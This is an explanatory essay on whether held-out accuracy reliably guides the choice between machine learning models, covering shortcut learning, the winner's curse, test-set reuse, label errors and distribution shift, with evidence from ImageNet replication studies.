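# Whether held-out accuracy reliably guides the choice between machine learning models

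## What a held-out score measures and what choosing by it assumes

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. A learning algorithm works out the sorting rules from training examples, each of which has a label, the category that a person or a record has already given it. Developers generally train several models, using different algorithms or settings. To choose one, they usually score them all on labelled examples that they kept out of training and take the model with the highest held-out accuracy, the share of those examples that it labels correctly. This method takes little effort and requires no insight into how any of the models works, but it can pick the wrong one.

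Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell posts on Christianity from posts on atheism in the 20 newsgroups collection, a standard set of posts to internet discussion groups. It labelled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. They also trained the same kind of classifier on a cleaned copy of the posts, after removing many of the features that would not help elsewhere, and it scored only 88.6%. They then tested both classifiers on 819 new web pages on each subject. The original classifier scored 57.3%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the cleaned one scored 69.0%. With 1,638 pages, the standard error of each figure is a little over one percentage point, so chance does not explain the 11.7-point gap.

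The original classifier had learned from words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* explains that the word is part of the email header. It is just as predictive in the held-out posts, where it appears in almost 20% of them but in only two on Christianity. Relying on the header therefore raised a classifier's held-out accuracy too. Deleting the headers does not solve the problem, because the names of frequent posters also indicate the group.

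Using later posts as the held-out set did not help either. According to *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, the standard split puts posts from before a certain date in the training set and posts from after it in the test set. In the page's demonstration on four of the groups, a simple classifier gets an F-score (an accuracy-like measure between 0 and 1) of 0.88 on the unaltered test posts and 0.77 once their headers, signatures and quoted passages are removed. The documentation advises users to strip this material out, and adds that the score will be lower because it is more realistic.

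Ribeiro and colleagues chose the newsgroups collection because they knew it was faulty, and comparing two classifiers on one dataset can show that a reversal happens but not how often. Which classifier is worse also depends on the task. The 94.0% classifier might well be the better tool for sorting more posts from the same groups and period, even though it relies on headers.

### Training, validation and test sets

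Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, defines accuracy by giving each prediction a loss of 0 if it matches the label and 1 if it does not. The error is the average loss over the examples, and accuracy is 1 minus the error. A model that gets 180 of 200 examples right has an error of 0.10 and an accuracy of 90%.

A model can memorise its training data, so its score on that data does not show whether it has learned a rule that works on new cases. In the holdout method, the developer therefore splits the labelled data at random and scores the model only on the part not used for training. Typically two thirds is used for training and one third for scoring, or 90% and 10% when data are plentiful.

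To choose between models, a developer divides the labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The learning algorithm fits each candidate on the training set. Candidates often differ only in their hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training starts, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The developer compares the candidates on the validation set, picks the best, and then scores it on the test set, which should be used only once. When labelled data are scarce, many developers use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, repeat until they have scored on every part, and average the five scores. As with a separate validation set, no model is scored on an example it trained on.

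A separate test set is needed because the highest validation score tends to overstate the selected model's accuracy. Even if ten models are equally accurate, their scores on a finite validation set will differ by chance, and the highest will tend to be above the model's true accuracy. This bias is called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures it on language model leaderboards by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves, ranking the models on one half and scoring the selected model on the other, with 200 splits per benchmark. The second half gives an unbiased score because it isn't used in the ranking. The inflation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it is about 1.4 times as large on a leaderboard with half as many tasks.

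### Level and order

A held-out score can be used to estimate how often a model will be right on future data or to rank several models. Choosing a model requires only the ranking, so the highest-scoring model may still be the right choice even if its score is inflated.

An error that lowers or raises every model's score by the same amount does not change which model scores highest. In Raschka's illustration, three models have estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If a bias lowers each estimate by ten points, to 65%, 60% and 55%, the ranking stays the same. The 65% would be a poor estimate of the top model's future accuracy, but that model would still be the right one to choose.

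Some researchers think held-out scores are useful mainly for ranking models. In *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that a statement like "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" has no scientific meaning because accuracy varies so much with the data, while the relative performance of models seems to carry over far better. Hardt goes further in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He is less confident about rankings of language models. Nobody who compares these models can control their training data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more material resembling the test.

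Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what has to be true before a held-out score supports any of these conclusions. They distinguish the empirical error, which is the average over the examples at hand, from the expected error, which is what the average would be over an unlimited supply of examples from the same source. The empirical error is a fair stand-in for the expected error under three conditions:

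- the held-out data are independent of the models, so that, for instance, no model trained on them;
- the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- there are enough of them.

All three conditions concern a single source of data, so they support a conclusion only about which model is better on more data of that kind. Applying the ranking to other data requires evidence that performance carries over. Choosing the most useful model also requires a measure of error that reflects how much harm different mistakes do. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model that beat an established operational forecasting system on several of the main measures of a benchmark called WeatherBench. GraphCast tends to produce smoothed, blurry forecasts at longer horizons, and the benchmark's standard measures give too little weight to missed storms,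 so an energy company should not choose which forecast to buy by benchmark ranking alone.

Even with costs set aside, choosing by held-out accuracy rests on a condition that developers rarely spell out: the model with the lower validation error must also have the lower error in deployment. A little algebra shows where this can break. For two models, let V be the difference between their error rates on the validation set, P the difference on unlimited data from the same source, and U the difference in use. Then

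U = V + (P − V) + (U − P).

The developer sees V but needs to know the sign of U. The term P − V is estimation error, which comes from a validation set that is too small or has been used for too many decisions. The term U − P comes from the change in data between development and use. The choice is wrong when the sum of these two terms is larger in magnitude than V and has the opposite sign. An error that affects both models equally cancels out of every difference, as Raschka notes.

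In the newsgroups case, where the held-out posts serve as the validation set, the original classifier's error rate was 5.4 points lower than the cleaned one's on those posts but 11.7 points higher on the web pages. The two extra terms therefore added up to 17.1 points, which is the difference between the 36.7 points of accuracy the original classifier lost in the move to web pages and the 19.6 points the cleaned one lost. Both held-out scores greatly overstated accuracy on the web pages, but choosing by them would still have worked if both classifiers had lost the same amount.

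### Four ways for the choice to fail

The condition can fail because the score is too noisy, because developers have reused the validation set too often, because the data in use differ from the development data (distribution shift) and this changes the models' ranking, or because models with the same score differ in ways the score doesn't show.

Noise is the most familiar of these. For a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy measured on 1,000 validation examples has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a half-point lead over another model is weak evidence. The evidence is somewhat stronger when both models are tested on the same examples, because an unusually easy set then raises both scores. With very little data, the ranking of models can become very unreliable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2023) examines few-shot learning, in which a model has to learn a new task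 from a handful of labelled examples. The study ranked candidate models by several estimates of their performance and compared each ranking with that of an oracle, a stand-in for true performance. The best estimate's ranking had a Spearman correlation of about 0.4 with the oracle's, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. All the estimates were too pessimistic, and the rankings suffered because the pessimism varied between models. The study judged effective model selection unlikely with the procedures then available.

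Reusing a validation set does harm more slowly. A developer checks the validation score, changes something, and keeps the change if the score rises. Some of these changes improve the model, but others only fit the peculiarities of that set of examples, and after enough rounds the set is no longer independent of the models being evaluated. *Datasets* calls this adaptive overfitting and quotes the standard advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. The field ignores this advice, and popular test sets go through tens of thousands of evaluations. Reuse matters for model selection, though, only if it has inflated some candidates' scores more than others'.

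Distribution shift made the newsgroups classifier fail. *Datasets* describes a spectrum. At one end, the new data are a fresh sample from the same distribution, and the ranking of models should stay the same. At the other, the new data amount to a different task, and the old ranking is no guide. Most practical cases lie in between, where the chapter concedes that judgement is still "more art than science".

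The result in these in-between cases often depends on how much each model relies on shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. The word also refers to the feature behind such a rule, like "Posting", which predicts the label in the collected data but predicts it less well, or not at all, where the model will be used. Leakage is a related problem in which the training and held-out data contain information about the label that will be missing in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome. A model could score well by using the ID numbers, but they would not help it predict outcomes for new patients. Shortcuts and leakage overlap,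 and the newsgroup headers are arguably an example of both, since web pages have none.

When two models tie, held-out accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Ribeiro and colleagues created such ties deliberately by adding ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, which made it weakly predictive. In the final test data, it appeared in 10% of both, which made it useless. They then trained pairs of random forests (a random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote) until they had pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Because they searched for such pairs, the experiment does not show how common they are. It does show that running one training procedure twice on the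 same data can produce models that perform about equally on validation data but differently on other data, which the literature calls underspecification.

When scores tie or mislead, a developer needs other evidence about what a model relies on. One option is a feature attribution, which explains a single prediction by scoring how much each part of the input influenced it. Ribeiro and colleagues discovered the trouble with "Posting" this way, using their method LIME. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post about the method, works through one newsgroup post to which a random forest had assigned a 0.57 probability of atheism. The attribution gave 0.14 and 0.12 of that to the words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the header. Without the two words, the probability drops to about 0.31 and the prediction flips to Christianity. The scores don't show that this is a bad reason to call a post atheist, so a reader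 has to know what a header is to recognize the problem.

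## What statistical theory guarantees, and what reuse of test sets has done in practice

Statistical theory has a firm grip on estimation error, but not on the effects of a change in the data between development and use.

### The margin for one model and for many

Suppose a developer scores one finished model on n held-out examples that come independently from a single source. The measured error is then an average of n independent values, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, says that the measured error misses the expected error by more than ε with a probability of at most

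2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this expression equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives a margin that holds with probability 1 − d:

ε = √(ln(2/d) / (2n)).

For 2,000 examples and d = 0.05, the margin is 3.0 percentage points. A model that scores 90% on those examples has a true accuracy between 87% and 93%, unless the sample is among the 5% least representative. The formula does not depend on how the model works or what data it was trained on, so it applies to both decision trees and neural networks.

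With k models there are k chances of a misleading score. The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so the limit becomes 2k exp(−2nε²), which is how Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write it. The margin that covers every model at once is then

ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n)).

The margin grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k is inside a logarithm. On the same 2,000 examples, the margin is 4.6 points for a hundred models, 5.7 for ten thousand and 6.6 for a million. These margins assume that the developer fixed the k models before seeing any score.

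With a margin of ε, the selected model's true error is also at most 2ε above that of the best candidate. This is because the selected model's true error is at most ε above its measured error, its measured error is no higher than the best candidate's, and the best candidate's measured error is at most ε above its true error. For a hundred models and 2,000 examples, 2ε is 9.1 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee when the candidates differ by one or two points.

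Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for the noisiest case, a model that is right half the time. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) did the exact calculation for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a validation set of 50,000 images. They assumed that every model had a true accuracy of 75.6%, the average of the 66 they studied. They found that one could test 257,397 such models with a 95% probability that every result would be within one percentage point of the true value, compared with about 550 under Hoeffding's inequality.

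### Comparing two models on the same examples

In a comparison of two models, examples on which both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the difference. Take two models with accuracies near 90% and 2,000 shared examples. One leads by 0.5 points, which is ten examples. Suppose that exactly one of the two is right on 100 examples, and that the leader wins 55 of these and loses 45. If the models were equally good, each of the 100 would be a coin toss. McNemar's test, the usual test for this situation, divides the difference by the square root of the total:

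z = (55 − 45) / √100 = 1.0.

A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, so the data do not establish which model is better. A 60–40 split, which is a lead of one percentage point, would just pass the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets would be even cruder. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.95 points instead of 0.5, and a lead would have to be about 1.9 points to be significant. Pairing helps more when the models' mistakes overlap more. If the half-point lead and the 5% rate of disagreement persisted on a larger test set, the lead would become significant at about 7,700 examples.

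The top entries on a leaderboard often have similar scores. Blum and Hardt studied a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a platform where teams compete to build the most accurate model. They took the ten entries with the best public scores and ran paired tests on 8,400 examples that had not been used to pick those ten. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the top one.

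### Why the winner's score is too high

We can estimate the size of the winner's curse with the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose that a hundred models all have a true accuracy of 90% and that their scores on 2,000 examples vary independently. Each score has a standard error of 0.67 points, and the highest of the hundred is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth, so the winner will score about 91.7%. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the winner's score is less inflated. If any two models differ in whether they are correct on 5% of the examples, the expected inflation falls from 1.7 points to about 0.9.

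This inflation can change which model is chosen as well as its score. If a developer tries one algorithm with a hundred settings and a rival with only one, the first will usually win even if all 101 models are equally good. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, split the error of a selection criterion into bias and variance. They argue that low variance matters at least as much as the lack of bias that developers often ask for, because a search over many settings will pick some that score well by chance. The danger is greatest with little data and many hyperparameters. Their study dealt with cross-validation, but they extend the conclusion to any criterion optimised on a finite sample, and they warn that it makes some common ways of reporting performance unreliable.

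An untouched test set corrects the final score but does not improve the developer's earlier choice of model, which was based on a noisy validation set.

### When earlier scores shape later models

When a developer keeps adjusting models in response to their scores, the union bound over k models no longer applies, because the later models depend on the held-out data.

When a developer chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error bound has to cover every model the developer could have built. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, and each value might lead to a different next model, so the kth model could be any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possibilities. The margin of error depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows in proportion to k instead of ln k, so the possible error grows like √(k/n). On 2,000 examples, the margin is 3.9 points for ten models fixed in advance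 and 13.4 points for the tenth model in an adaptive sequence.

Blum and Hardt show that a determined competitor can do this much harm. In their attack on a yes/no task, the competitor submits random guesses, keeps every submission that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among those for each example. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. By a rough calculation, 500 random submissions are enough to raise that score to about 58%. The final entry is still right only half the time on the other 8,000 labels, because it contains no knowledge of the task. Combining whichever models happened to score well is normal practice and works by the same mechanism, although nobody develops a product from random guesses.

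Ordinary analysis can go wrong without any ill intent. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, cites a simulation by Freedman. In it, an analyst fits an equation to variables unrelated to the outcome, drops the ones that look insignificant and refits the equation on the same data. The second fit shows significant relationships that do not exist.

Under their remedy, the reusable holdout, the developer may do anything with the training set but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If a model does about as well on fresh data as on the training set, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing more. The developer gets a new estimate only when the model has overfitted the training set. The proof rests on differential privacy, which means that changing any single record barely alters the probability of any result. An analysis that depends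 so little on individual records cannot fit their peculiarities. The number of questions a developer can safely ask is then exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of times the developer overfits the training set grows no faster than the square of that size. On artificial data, a simple classifier overfitted an ordinary held-out set but not the reusable one.

In Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a simpler scheme for competitions, the organiser publishes a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, there can be only about a hundred improvements however many entries the team submits, so there are few enough possible score histories for a union bound to cover them. For k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error then shrinks roughly as the cube root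 of log(k)/n, so thousands of submissions do limited harm. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from the photo-quality competition, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That competition had seen little overfitting to begin with, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm there but is weaker evidence of how much it helps. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later reported a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the sample is small.

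### What years of reuse have done

Most developers and competition organisers have kept using plain scores, so it is possible to check how much harm this does. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification competitions on Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides every test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score throughout the competition, but learn their private score only when it ends. If they had adapted their models to the public examples, public scores should be higher than private ones.

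Competitors mostly did not overfit to the public scores. In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points and was negative about as often as positive. The largest competition attracted 35,247 submissions and showed no visible gap. Among the top 10% of entries, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four most popular competitions showed deviations of about one point, and in one of them the private scores were higher. Finer statistical tests did find more discrepancies than chance would explain, but with test sets of 100,000 examples or more, such tests detect effects far too small to matter when choosing a model.

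Five competitions had larger gaps. In the one with the largest gap, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. Three others had a public or private part with 90 to 209 examples, and the fifth had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, but say this recommendation needs broader study.

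The meta-analysis compares scores rather than ranks because, when hundreds of teams have almost the same score, noise alone will reshuffle them, so a large change in the ranking is not a sign of overfitting. Such a reshuffle matters little to a developer who needs one good model, since the models that trade places are about equally accurate on that kind of data. A more serious reservation is that contestants knew the private score would decide the prizes, which gave them a reason not to optimize for the public one.

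Research benchmarks offer no such incentive, but the results are similar. For *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, by following the original procedure. He found no evidence that models had adapted to the old questions after more than five years of heavy use. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) list the same finding for several other benchmarks, including ImageNet, for which researchers also built a new test set. They add that nearly all of this evidence concerns classification, and that reusing test sets may do more harm in tasks where a model predicts a number. The pattern has broadly continued on Kaggle, where *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally rise and fall together over a competition, though with considerable variance.

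Small test sets remain a concern. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) relays a warning from ARC Prize, which runs an abstract reasoning competition. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. Hoeffding's margin on 100 tasks is 25 points even for 10,000 models fixed in advance, but the competition's entrants could adjust their systems after every score.

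### Why the overfitting has been so mild

Theory allows far more overfitting than anyone has found. One of several explanations, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models are similar. They compared all 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. When models are this similar, a sample that overstates the accuracy of one tends to overstate the accuracy of the others too, so testing a hundred models creates far fewer than a hundred separate chances of error. The similarity also makes paired comparisons more precise.

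It is less clear how much the similarity between models explains. From pairwise agreement alone, Mania and colleagues can prove only that ImageNet can safely test four times as many models. This hardly changes the margin, which depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Under the stronger assumption that models err independently once the easy images are set aside, the number rises to 100 million. But a developer who reacts only to whether each score went up or down could follow 67 million different paths in 26 rounds, which is already most of that number.

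The way people use scores probably matters as much. Blum and Hardt note that an analyst who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. Mania and colleagues mention two other ideas from the literature, that a task with many categories is harder to overfit than a yes/no task and that analysts may make little use of old results. They expect the full explanation to combine several of these. None of these factors protects a developer from overfitting when an automated search tries thousands of settings on a few hundred examples.

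### Wrong labels

Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't account for wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. It estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong. In ImageNet's validation set it identified 2,916 errors, about 6% of the images. But when the study removed or corrected the wrong labels in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the ranking of the models stayed the same.

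A short calculation shows why that can happen. Suppose a yes/no test set has a random 6% of its labels flipped. A model with true accuracy a agrees with a correct label in a share a of cases, and with a flipped label in a share 1 − a, so its measured accuracy is

0.94a + 0.06(1 − a) = 0.06 + 0.88a.

Models with true accuracies of 90% and 88% will score 85.2% and 83.4%. Both scores are too low and the gap is slightly smaller, but the better model still scores higher. The developer needs somewhat more data to distinguish the smaller gap from noise.

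Systematic labelling mistakes can distort a comparison more than random ones, because a model can learn them from training data that the same people labelled. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test images have a wrong label. Model P finds the true category of 850 of the 940 correctly labelled images and 50 of the 60 mislabelled ones, and repeats the annotators' mistake on another 5. For Model Q, the corresponding figures are 845, 20 and 35. P is right on 900 images and Q on 865, but against the test labels P scores 855 and Q scores 880. In the worst case, wrong labels can shift the difference between two models by twice their share, so 6% of wrong labels could in principle reverse a lead of up to 12 points. Whether they do depends on how much more one model has learned the annotators' mistakes than the other. The unchanged rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 suggest that the models there had learned such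 mistakes about equally.

### What theory leaves open when the data change

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets, since their largest gap came from a split that was not random. Here theory has much less to offer. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the typical form of the available guarantees. For a model f, a development distribution D and a distribution in use D′,

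|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc is accuracy and d is a measure of the distance between the two distributions. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The inequality then follows at once, because "the model is right" is itself an event.

This limits how far each model's accuracy can move but not the direction, so two models can move in opposite directions. A developer can be sure that the order survives only if one model leads by more than 2d, where d is the furthest either accuracy can move. If d is 5 points, the lead must be more than 10 points.

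This helps little when there is a shortcut, as three invented models illustrate. Model A relies on a shortcut that agrees with the label in 95% of validation cases but only 50% of cases in use. Model B relies on a feature that agrees with the label in 85% of cases, both in validation and in use. Model C relies on a different shortcut, which agrees with the label in 85% of validation cases and 50% of cases in use.

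| Model | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% |
| B | 85% | 85% |
| C | 85% | 50% |

A is 10 points more accurate than B on the validation set but 35 points less accurate in use. B and C tie on the validation set but differ by 35 points in use. The distance between the two distributions is at least 45 points, because A's shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in the validation distribution and 50% of the time in use. The bound therefore allows B's accuracy in use to be as low as 40%. It would guarantee that A stays ahead of B only if A led by more than 90 points on the validation set.

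Collecting more validation data would only make the developer more confident in the mistake. If A and B err independently, A alone is right on about 285 of 2,000 validation examples and B alone on about 85. McNemar's z is above 10, so the developer will pick A with great confidence. The test result is correct, because A is better on data of that kind. A would also remain the better model in use as long as its shortcut agreed with the label in more than 85% of cases. The right choice therefore depends on how often the two agree in use, which the validation set can't establish.

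If the errors of B and C are independent, exactly one of them is right on about a quarter of the validation examples, which is a sign that they rely on different evidence. But each is right equally often on those examples, and the developer cannot tell from the validation data which feature will remain predictive.

Ties like this occur with real data. Miller and colleagues trained many models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals that supplied training data ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. On several other pairs of datasets, they found that accuracy on the new data followed accuracy on the old almost exactly. The inequality is consistent with both results, so a developer can find out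 which to expect only by measuring accuracy on new data.

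## The same models scored on two datasets

The best evidence for choosing models by held-out accuracy comes from experiments in which researchers score many models on held-out data and again on data from another source, then check whether the same models score highest on both.

### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same larger collection as the original dataset, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. They used the new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet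 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, to test models from a decade of research.

Every model did worse on the new images. The losses were 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, and the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy (in percent) from the old one:

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

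CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

Both slopes are above 1, so the gaps between models were wider on the new images. Two CIFAR-10 models that score 95% and 90% on the original images would score about 87.9% and 79.4% on the new ones, and the 5-point lead would grow to 8.5 points. Unlike in the newsgroups case, the higher-scoring models lost less accuracy, so the original ranking was a good guide.

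The models that did change rank had similar original scores. The first and fourth ImageNet models scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the original images. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, where the fourth model ranked first and the first model ranked third.

Sampling error cannot explain the drops, because it is only about one point for 10,000 images. Overfitting to the old test sets is also an unlikely explanation, since it should have hurt the newest models most and they lost least. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in an earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). In the later paper, they attribute the drops to the new images being slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, ImageNet accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. Miller and colleagues point out that people do about equally well on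 the old and new sets, so whatever makes the new images harder affects the models much more than it affects people.

ObjectNet is a harsher change of data than a rebuilt test set, because the viewpoint, background and rotation of each object were deliberately varied in its photographs. ImageNet models lose 40 to 45 points of accuracy on it. Even so, Miller and colleagues report that an earlier study by Taori and colleagues found a linear trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ObjectNet.

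### The same architectures on unrelated images

Many developers take an architecture, the design of a neural network before training, and train it on their own data instead of deploying a finished model. They need to know whether the architecture that scored best on one dataset will also score best after training on another.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* with a dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. It is the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but shares none of ImageNet's categories. An algorithm picked the images from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with definitions of the categories. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a neural network could tell which one an image came from 97.0% of the time.

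Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to recent designs. They worried that an experimenter who knew the ImageNet ranking might keep adjusting a model until it had the same rank on ImageNot, so they fixed the number of training runs for each architecture in advance and allowed a wider search only if a model failed to train at all.

The nine models ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were far lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine models, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

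Nine models can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so an identical ranking would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But most of these architectures were major advances on earlier ones, so large differences between them were to be expected. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that their procedure has trouble separating models of similar ability. When they trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 three times, the order held on average, but in some of these experiments the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. They also discuss earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who found that rankings did not replicate cleanly on several smaller and older image datasets, although accuracy on those datasets still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet.

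Results like these are the basis for Hardt's thesis that model rankings replicate but scores do not. He and Salaudeen conclude that a benchmark can rank models well even with noisy labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka find the same contrast between rankings and scores in several other alternatives to ImageNet. They add that the ranking stays largely the same under different measures of accuracy, such as counting a prediction as correct if the label is among the model's five best guesses, while the size of the gaps between models depends more on the measure. Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concedes in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that it is less clear why rankings are so stable.

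### Accuracy on the line

In the broadest test of the pattern, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and scored them on many pairs of datasets. For each pair, they plotted every model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a rising line, the model with higher held-out accuracy is usually more accurate on the new data too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

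Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the points in an ordinary plot have to bend as they approach that limit. Miller and colleagues therefore plotted each accuracy as its probit, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of 50% is 0, of 90% is 1.28, of 95% is 1.64 and of 99% is 2.33. This scale stretches differences near 100%, so a rise from 50% to 60% covers 0.25 and a rise from 89% to 99% covers 1.10. It doesn't change the order of the models, because a higher accuracy always has a higher probit.

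If the line passed through zero with a slope of 0.7 on this scale, models with held-out accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would score about 82%, 88% and 95% on the new data. All three would lose accuracy by different amounts but keep their order.

The fit was often extremely close. Miller and colleagues measured it by R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the set that Recht and colleagues built, R² was 0.996. It was 0.984 for models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy in the satellite test was measured in the region where each model did worst. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it less training data moved it along the line.

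The fit was looser for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The test images came from cameras in places that had supplied no training images, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained only on wildlife photographs. The two groups also followed different lines, so the same held-out accuracy corresponds to a different expected accuracy at new cameras in each group. A developer therefore can't rely on a single trend to choose between a model from one group and a model from the other.

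### Wide ranges and close candidates

A high R² across hundreds of models does not guarantee the right choice between two similar ones. The table below converts R² into the chance that the model with the higher held-out accuracy also does better on the new data, assuming that the models' probits are normally distributed and scatter evenly around the line. The last column is for two models whose held-out accuracies are a tenth of a standard deviation apart on the probit scale, which is roughly 0.8 points if the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points.

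| New data | R² | Same order, two models picked at random | Same order, two close models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 98% | 87% |
| Satellite images | 0.984 | 96% | 71% |
| Wildlife, first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 89% | 58% |
| Wildlife, trained from scratch | 0.536 | 76% | 53% |

For the wildlife models trained from scratch, using held-out accuracy to choose between two close candidates is barely better than choosing at random. These figures slightly understate how well held-out accuracy guides the choice, because some of the scatter around each line comes from sampling error in the test scores rather than real differences between models.

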